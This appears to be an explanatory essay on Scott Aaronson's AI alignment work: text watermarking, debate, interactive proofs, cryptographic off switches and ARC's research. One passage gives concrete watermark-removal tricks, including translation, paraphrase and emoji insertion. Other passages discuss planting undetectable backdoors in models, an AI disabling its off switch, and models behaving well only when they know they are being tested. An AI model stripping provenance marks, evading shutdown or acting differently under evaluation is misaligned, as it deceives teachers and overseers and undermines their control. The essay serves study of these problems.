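Filan asked how to choose N. If N were 1, the software would always favour the same words and people would notice. If N were 500, the detector could not recognise a snippet of 20 tokens. Aaronson said that if you expect people to change one word in K, N should be smaller than K, but otherwise as large as possible. With N = 5, replacing one token alters at most five N-grams, so a student who changes a few words or reorders the paragraphs weakens the signal without removing it.

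A student can remove the watermark by asking for the essay in French and putting it through Google Translate, or by having a weaker model paraphrase it. Aaronson told Filan that he didn't know how to defend against either method. By 2026 he had added a simpler trick, in which the student asks for an emoji between the words and then deletes the emojis. The remaining N-grams are different from the ones the software scored.

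Filan also asked whether OpenAI could publish the key. Anyone could then check a text without OpenAI's help, but a cheat could keep editing until the detector stopped responding. Filan added that a rival company could make a chatbot say horrible things and watermark the output to blame OpenAI. Aaronson agreed that the key should stay secret to prevent such forgeries. He also suggested a simpler safeguard, a link to an official copy of the conversation.

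If only OpenAI held the secret key, the police would have to trust the company when it said that a text wasn't GPT's. Aaronson wanted a scheme in which only the company could insert the watermark but anyone could check it, and he did not know how to build one. In October 2023, Jaiden Fairoze and colleagues proposed such a scheme in *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models*. The company signs the opening passage with a private key, then chooses later passages so that their fingerprints spell out the signature. Anyone with the public key can verify the signature, but editing the opening passage makes the check fail.

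Aaronson's method is a wrapper around the model, and he could not put the watermark inside it. The method works only when the company controls the server, because anyone who downloads a model's weights can run it without the wrapper. Hiding a watermark in the weights would be closely related to planting a cryptographic backdoor, which he was also thinking about.

Later theory has clarified which edits a watermark can survive. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) gives a scheme that still works if the edited text approximates enough blocks of the original. But Boaz Barak and colleagues argued that no watermark can withstand every attack. Their attacker makes many small changes and keeps only those that preserve the text's quality, until the result is effectively a fresh sample. Two of Aaronson's readers doubted the premise, because some equally good versions of a text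 may be reachable only by a complete rewrite. One added that the attack might take an astronomical number of steps. Aaronson called the assumptions plausible.

He has more hope for semantic watermarking, which marks the ideas in a text rather than its particular tokens. In December 2025 Aaronson said that how to do this, or even define it, was still an open question. Eight months later he wrote that a recent method "actually seems to work", though without any theoretical guarantee. One reader pointed out that the method takes its context from the meaning but still marks single tokens, so an attacker could rewrite the text locally.

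### Why OpenAI held it back

In April 2023, the month the AXRP episode came out, OpenAI commissioned a survey that found four-to-one support worldwide for an AI detection tool. Willison (2024), in *4th August 2024*, quotes the figure from a Wall Street Journal investigation. In another survey, nearly a third of loyal ChatGPT users said the technology would put them off, according to the extract in OODA Loop's *There's a Tool to Catch Students Cheating With ChatGPT*. By the time the Journal published its story in August 2024, the tool had been ready for about a year, and one insider said that releasing it was "just a matter of pressing a button".

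OpenAI said publicly that bad actors could easily get around the watermark and that the tool might discourage non-native English speakers from using AI to help them write, according to BTW Media's *OpenAI's text watermarking method for detecting AI-generated text*. But Aaronson said in 2025 that the company had feared, among other things, that customers would hate the idea and leave for a competitor without a watermark. In 2026 he called this its main worry.

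The survey of loyal users supports Aaronson's account, but OpenAI's concern about non-native speakers was reasonable. Anthropic, which makes Claude, confirms in *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) that Claude's translations carry its watermark, because Claude chooses every word. An essay that someone wrote in Polish and had Claude translate could therefore get the same result from the detector as an essay written entirely by Claude.

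Aaronson foresaw the commercial problem. In the 2022 lecture he hoped that watermarking would become an industry standard, like robots.txt, the file that asks search engines not to index a website. He warned that such measures might work only while a few companies, such as DeepMind, OpenAI, Google and Facebook, were years ahead of everyone else and all agreed to be responsible. In the summer of 2023, the White House got voluntary promises from OpenAI, Google and others to develop ways of marking AI content, as the Columbia Journalism Review recounts. The promises did not settle the question of watermarking text. A company that watermarks alone gives its customers a reason to leave, and *Position* (2025), a paper on the barriers to adoption, points out that customers can also run open models on their own computers.

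Whoever runs an open-weight model can choose whether to watermark its output. One of Aaronson's readers, at Claremont Graduate University, reported that vLLM, a popular program for running such models, now offers a version of his watermark as an option. The university plans to use it to check that students did their assignments with its own model and not another AI. This works because the university controls the server, as OpenAI does, but someone running a model themselves to cheat would leave the option off.

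### Google, then Europe

Google was the exception and began watermarking Gemini's text in 2024. Its system, SynthID, resembles Aaronson's but draws several candidate tokens and chooses one through a knockout tournament, in which keyed random numbers decide each match. Google tested the watermark on about 20 million responses and found no significant difference in users' ratings. This result is consistent with the mathematics and is good evidence that people don't notice the watermark.

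But the watermark was little help to teachers. Aaronson complained that people had to apply to use the detector and that Google was too restrictive with access. Mowshowitz calls the same detector public in *This Is Fine*, but Aaronson had heard from many colleagues who wanted a way to catch students using AI, so his account probably better reflects the experience of people who needed a detector.

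Voluntary promises had not led companies to mark AI-generated text. Aaronson had hoped that California would require watermarks, but it exempted text. Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act does cover text, as United Nations University notes, and requires providers to mark their systems' output in a way that software can detect. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026, with a transition period for older models. A code of practice sets out how to comply. Signing it is voluntary, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, though the law binds providers whether or not they sign. Google and Anthropic signed it in July.

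In August, Anthropic announced that Claude would carry a version of SynthID, and traced the whole family of methods back to Aaronson's 2022 proposal. Some customers reacted much as OpenAI had feared. In *Anthropic's 'Watermark' Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing* (2026), published on Daring Fireball, the technology blogger John Gruber called it "patently offensive" that anything except his own needs should affect the text Claude wrote for him. Aaronson replied that Gruber didn't understand pseudorandomness. He argued that the software always draws one text from many possible texts, so there was no original for the watermark to spoil. He was right about the mathematics, but his reply doesn't address customers who object to the watermark's purpose.

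OpenAI followed on 5 October. Its watermark, textGrain, would reach ChatGPT users in the EU first, and OpenAI said it matched or exceeded SynthID, according to the report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Adding Text Watermarking In ChatGPT and Codex* (2026). Developers elsewhere could opt in. Southern (2026) reported in *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In* that OpenAI's own tests showed editing could weaken the signal. OpenAI said in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) that researchers would get access to the detector first.

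Teachers may still have to wait for Anthropic's detector, which is in private preview, although educational organisations can apply, according to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*. Anthropic marks Claude's text worldwide because it has no lasting way to limit the watermark to one region. Under the plan OpenAI announced in October, an American who objects to Claude's watermark can still switch to ChatGPT. OpenAI had feared losing users in this way when it shelved its own watermark.

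## What complexity theory can and cannot do for alignment

The watermark was Aaronson's main success at OpenAI, but the company had hired him in the hope that humans could check a superhuman AI using methods from complexity theory. Complexity theorists have known since 1990 how someone with little computing power can check the claims of someone with unlimited computing power who may be lying.

### Checking a prover you don't trust

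This hope is based on the theorem IP = PSPACE, which means that two classes of problems are the same. IP contains the problems whose answers a weak verifier can check by questioning an all-powerful prover, in an exchange called an interactive proof. PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve, however long it takes, with memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length.

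On AXRP, Aaronson imagined a superintelligent alien coming to Earth. Nobody would be surprised if it beat us all at chess. But it could also prove to us that White has a forced win, or that perfect play leads to a draw, in a short conversation that required only small computations on our side. (Strictly, the theorem is about problems of growing size, so it covers chess on ever larger boards with a limit on the number of moves.)

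The method turns logic into algebra. "White can force a win" means that White has a move such that, for every reply, White has another move, and so on until checkmate. You can write that as a long logical formula, with 1 for true and 0 for false. "A and B" becomes the product AB, and "not A" becomes 1 − A. This makes the formula a polynomial, so the verifier can also plug in other numbers from a large finite field, a number system that wraps around like a clock.

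Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points, so if the prover gives a false polynomial, it will almost certainly differ from the true one at a random point. The verifier picks a point at random and asks the prover to justify the value there, which leads to a claim about a slightly simpler polynomial. A prover who lied in the first round has to keep lying until the claim is simple enough for the verifier to check alone. If the field has a million times as many numbers as the degree, the chance that a false polynomial matches the true one at the chosen point is at most one in a million in any one round.

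Aaronson told Filan that he was never quite able to make this more than an analogy for alignment. Every step depends on having a formal statement. The rules of chess define what it means for White to win, but nobody has a definition of a good AI that could be turned into a polynomial. In his 2025 talk *Theory and AI Alignment*, Aaronson asked whether finding such a definition wasn't "like, 90% of the problem".

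In their weekly calls, Aaronson would report on his watermark, and Ilya Sutskever would tell him to keep working on it, but that he really wanted to know "the complexity theoretic definition of goodness". Aaronson would promise to keep thinking. He told the story in his November 2022 lecture, and in the later AXRP interview he said it was almost becoming a joke.

Sutskever's reason for asking was that "we tried it and it worked" is no longer good enough when the concern is safety, Aaronson recalled in the comments on the 2025 blog post *Theoretical Computer Science for AI Alignment … and More*. A method that has worked on every model so far may fail on the first one clever enough to get around it, so what people can prove matters a great deal.

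Where a formal statement does exist, people can already check provers more capable than themselves. An AI that writes a proof in Lean doesn't have to be honest, because a small program checks every step. That check doesn't help people understand the proof. After Physical Superintelligence's AI proved Aaronson and Ambainis's conjecture, the startup suggested that a group of theorists write an explanation for humans. Aaronson had put the startup and the theorists in touch, according to the acknowledgements in *Proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture* (2026).

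### Debate between AIs

OpenAI's alignment team was most excited about a related idea, in which two AIs argue and a human judges. In the 2022 lecture, Aaronson explained it using the example of his physicist colleagues, who tell him crazy-sounding things about imaginary time and wormholes. He can't tell whether to believe any one of them, but he can judge a little better when they argue with each other.

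In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate and showed that, with perfect play, it lets a weak judge settle any question in PSPACE. The judge can also be a person with an informal idea of goodness, which seems to avoid the need to define goodness. But the guarantee then depends on the person judging each small step correctly, and no one has proved that people will.

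Debate has another weakness even when the judge is reliable. A dishonest AI can break a false claim into pieces so that its opponent would have to solve an intractable problem to find the flawed one. In June 2025 the UK AI Security Institute published *Avoiding obfuscation with prover-estimator debate*, which proposes a remedy. One AI breaks the claim into smaller claims, and the other estimates how likely each is to be true. An honest debater can then win with about as much computing power as a dishonest one, if the answer doesn't depend on tiny changes in those estimates.

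This is real progress on the mathematics, but some of the people closest to the work worry about the pace. In June 2026, researchers from the institute's alignment team and the startup Timaeus founded Sequent, a nonprofit that looks for ways to be more confident that superintelligent AI is safe. According to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 461*, they founded it because they thought alignment was "not on track".

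### A cryptographic off switch

Aaronson's second project at OpenAI was less developed than the watermark. One of the oldest ideas in AI safety is to give a powerful AI an off switch, and the standard objection is that a smart enough AI will expect this and disable it. Aaronson proposed using cryptography to hide the switch inside the model. Its trainers would plant a backdoor that shuts the model down only when it receives a secret input. In the 2025 talk the secret input was "ROSEBUD456". Even an AI that could read all its own weights would need an astronomical amount of time to find it.

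Aaronson wanted to put to good use an idea that Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues had meant as a warning. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) gives the example of a bank that pays a company called Snoogle to train a model that approves or rejects loans. Snoogle plants a backdoor, then sells customers advice on which digits of their application to change so that the model always approves the loan. The bank can test the model as much as it likes without noticing anything wrong.

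Goldwasser and colleagues gave three constructions:

| Networks | What the inspector can see | What must be hard |
|---|---|---|
| Any model | Only the model's answers | Inverting some one-way function |
| One hidden layer, with cosine neurons | All the weights and the training data | Finding short vectors in lattices |
| One hidden layer, with ReLU neurons | All the weights and the training data | Sparse PCA, or finding a planted clique |

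The first construction adds a digital signature check to the model. If part of the input is a valid signature of the rest, the check overrides the model's answer. An AI that could read its own weights might notice the check, but it still couldn't find an input that passes it.

The other two hide the backdoor in the random numbers that set the network's first layer, so that no efficient program can tell a tampered network from an untampered one. On AXRP, Aaronson described only the planted clique version. Someone takes a random graph, secretly picks a large group of its points and connects every pair of them. Finding the group seems so hard that computer scientists assume it is hard when they prove other theorems.

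These results are far from providing an off switch for GPT. The constructions that remain undetectable under full inspection work only for networks with a single hidden layer, whose weights stay random while training adjusts the output layer. In the lecture, Aaronson called extending them to deep networks an open problem but thought it plausible.

By 2025 Aaronson was also warning of technical issues in the paper by Goldwasser and colleagues, which Sam Gunn, Miranda Christ and Neekon Vafa had pointed out. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) describes one of these issues and credits it to Christ and Gunn. Goldwasser and colleagues had not analysed how well someone without the key could find inputs that fool the model. In the lattice construction, such a person can do this more effectively than the key holder. The backdoor is still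 undetectable, but the key gives its holder no special power, so the backdoor would be of little use as an off switch because outsiders could trigger it too.

Bogdanov and colleagues solved this for a class of deep networks. The first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, and the later layers must not stretch or shrink differences too much. Their backdoored networks are so close to networks without a backdoor that even an inspector with unlimited computing power could barely tell them apart. The key holder's advantage grows exponentially with the amount of compression. But the key lets its holder find two very different inputs that the network treats as nearly the same, whereas the off switch Aaronson wanted needs one strange input that makes the network behave very differently.

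Others have tried to work with models more like the ones people use. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) extends the sparse PCA approach to image classifiers with many layers. It also describes an earlier method by Kalavasis and colleagues for planting backdoors in language models, which requires a cryptographic tool that is still far too slow to use.

All of these schemes rely on problems that people believe, but haven't proved, are hard, and the schemes have to withstand a superintelligence. Relying on such problems seemed safer in 2022. Aaronson (2026), in *Archive for the ‘Complexity’ Category*, reports that in October 2026 an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption about how hard it is to satisfy a list of logical conditions. The new algorithm is only slightly faster than exponential and doesn't break lattice cryptography, but theorists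 had based a great deal of work on the hypothesis.

Aaronson's most basic caveat is that an AI might still be able to remove a switch that nobody can find. He doesn't yet know how to define a switch that an AI couldn't remove without unacceptably damaging its own abilities.

### Christiano's programme and the trouble with interpretability

Aaronson's former student Paul Christiano had helped persuade OpenAI that complexity theory mattered for alignment. By the time of the AXRP interview, Christiano had left to found the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and was sending Aaronson drafts of his papers. Some were about eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to report the information it has learned, even when a false report would look better. Others tried to formalise heuristic arguments, which make mathematicians confident of things they can't prove. Mathematicians often assume,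 for example, that two quantities are independent until someone finds a reason they aren't.

Filan (2023) later discussed the purpose of this with Mark Xu of ARC. The hope was that a formal theory of heuristic arguments would define mathematically what it means for something strange to happen inside a network, so that people would have a warning before an AI turned on them.

Aaronson liked the programme very much as science. He said the papers read almost like calls to the community to formalise ideas that very talented people had not managed to formalise themselves. He would love to think about heuristic arguments in number theory even if they had nothing to do with AI. But Christiano had always seen a much stronger link to alignment than he did. As he understood the reasoning, alignment needs AI that people can explain, so researchers should first take a detour to settle what explanation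 and causality are, which philosophers have argued about for millennia. He added that the programme's success might also make AI more capable.

He didn't think the detour was hopeless. By the early twentieth century logicians had formalised what a proof is, which a mathematician of the 1700s would probably have called impossible. Judea Pearl has begun to formalise causality, with a language that separates "the ground is wet because it rained" from "it rained because the ground is wet". But explanation may be harder to formalise than proof. A pebble falls because spacetime is curved, because the Earth is near or because someone let go of it, and which answer is right depends on why you asked.

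Interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained models, has made progress without such a theory. Aaronson admired this work and thought much of the near-term hope for AI safety rested on it. He had hoped his skills would help, but found that researchers mostly tried things to see what worked, with no theoretical guarantee that any of it would. He had been pretty good at writing code 20 years earlier but never at software engineering, and OpenAI had hundreds of engineers who could do this work better. His niche was cryptography in or around a model. The watermark suited him because he could prove theorems about the wrapper around the model without understanding anything inside the model.

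### The group in Austin

Aaronson gave *Theory and AI Alignment* as a remote talk in October 2025, at a workshop held by the UK institute. He had announced the grant for his group that spring, when he already had two PhD students and several undergraduates working on alignment. He wanted the group to be a "consulting shop" to which anyone in the field could bring a theoretical problem, and some of its members were working closely with ARC.

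He admitted in the talk that after a few years he still had no "systematic answer" to what theorists could do for alignment. He offered a collection of problems where theory had helped or plausibly could. This is consistent with what he told Filan in 2023, but the problems had become much more precise.

The best example came from Christiano. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed that every outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason. If 11 percent of the digits of pi were 3s, someone should be able to explain why. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this into a conjecture about reversible circuits, which never send two different inputs to the same output.

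A conjecture from ARC concerns whether a reversible circuit on 3n bits ever turns an input ending in n zeros into an output ending in n zeros. If n is 10 and the circuit is random, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing such an output, so about a thousand should do so. The chance that none does is roughly e^(−1024). ARC conjectures that whenever none does, there is a short explanation that a fast checking program would accept, although for 99 percent of random circuits the program would accept nothing. If that figure were 100 percent, the explanation would amount to a proof, and the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists think is false.

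Aaronson loves the question but is sceptical of the conjecture. He suspects that when a circuit has such an unlikely property, the reason may usually be inscrutable. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar and Aaronson, 2025) explains that the conjecture, if true, would be evidence that rare behaviour leaves a structure people can detect. If it is false, we should expect AI models to contain inscrutable circuits. Even if it is true, it would not give people explanations they could read, since ARC asks only that a program can check them.

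AI models are neural networks, which may differ from reversible circuits in ways that matter. The obvious version of the question for networks is whether some input makes every output negative, which Aaronson suggests thinking of as the "kill all humans" outcome. But the question is pointless for many deep random networks, because they give nearly the same output for every input. Aaronson and John Dunbar, an undergraduate at UT Austin, worked out when this happens.

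It depends on the activation function, the simple nonlinear function that each neuron applies to its input. ReLU, a common choice, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0. Because its outputs are never negative, they are correlated even when the inputs aren't. By Dunbar and Aaronson's formula, two uncorrelated inputs have a correlation of about 0.32 after one layer of ReLU, 0.49 after two and 0.60 after three, and the correlation keeps rising slowly towards 1.

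The fix is to subtract ReLU's average output on normally distributed inputs, which is 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. (Aaronson's blog mistakenly gives 1/√π.) Once the correlation is small, it shrinks by about a quarter with each layer. In general, Dunbar and Aaronson showed that a wide random network with suitably scaled weights gives nearly independent outputs for different inputs exactly when its activation function is nonlinear and averages zero on normally distributed inputs. The function tanh meets both conditions without adjustment.

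For most activation functions, the result requires a network exponentially wider than it is deep. It also assumes random weights, while a real model's weights come from training. Aaronson said the result lets people ask Christiano's question properly about networks but doesn't answer it.

Aaronson learned from Eric Neyman at ARC of the question of how much it would help to watch a model's whole training as well as study its finished weights, and whether a short digest of the training would do just as well. Aaronson proposed a possible counterexample based on RSA encryption. You raise a number to an enormous power x, divide the result by the product of two large primes and keep the remainder. The remainder stands for the model and x for its training. There is a short digest of x that would let you raise any other number to the same power, but nobody knows how to compute it efficiently without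 factoring the product.

*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* says the Alignment Research Center (ARC) now plans to monitor training, because someone could in principle use cryptography to hide how a finished model works. ARC has also made progress on a more concrete goal, which its *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes as understanding a network's outputs better than one could by running it on random inputs. For simple networks with random weights, ARC can now estimate the average output more efficiently than by such sampling. But it doesn't fully understand how structure explains a surprising behaviour in any non-trivial case. It has also recently spent very little time on what an AI should be aligned to, and Sutskever's question is still open.

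### Generalisation beyond the training data

Aaronson argued in the talk that alignment can be seen as a problem of generalisation. In the 1980s, theorists explained why a simple enough rule that fits enough examples will probably work on new examples from the same source. They have no comparable theory for examples unlike the training examples.

Any model that a reputable company releases will have said in testing that it loves humans and would never help build a biological weapon. It may keep acting that way after release, or it may have said so only because it knew it was being tested. Yudkowsky doubts that good behaviour in testing will generalise, because a system can learn what people approve of without caring about it. Aaronson wondered whether theorists could explain the successful generalisation seen so far by showing that models tend to learn rules that depend on only a few features,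 or that separate the cases by the widest margin.

Such a theorem might not need a definition of goodness, since it would only have to show that the behaviour people approved of in testing will continue. But it would need some assumption about what the new situations have in common with the tested ones, and nobody has tested an AI in a world where it could win.
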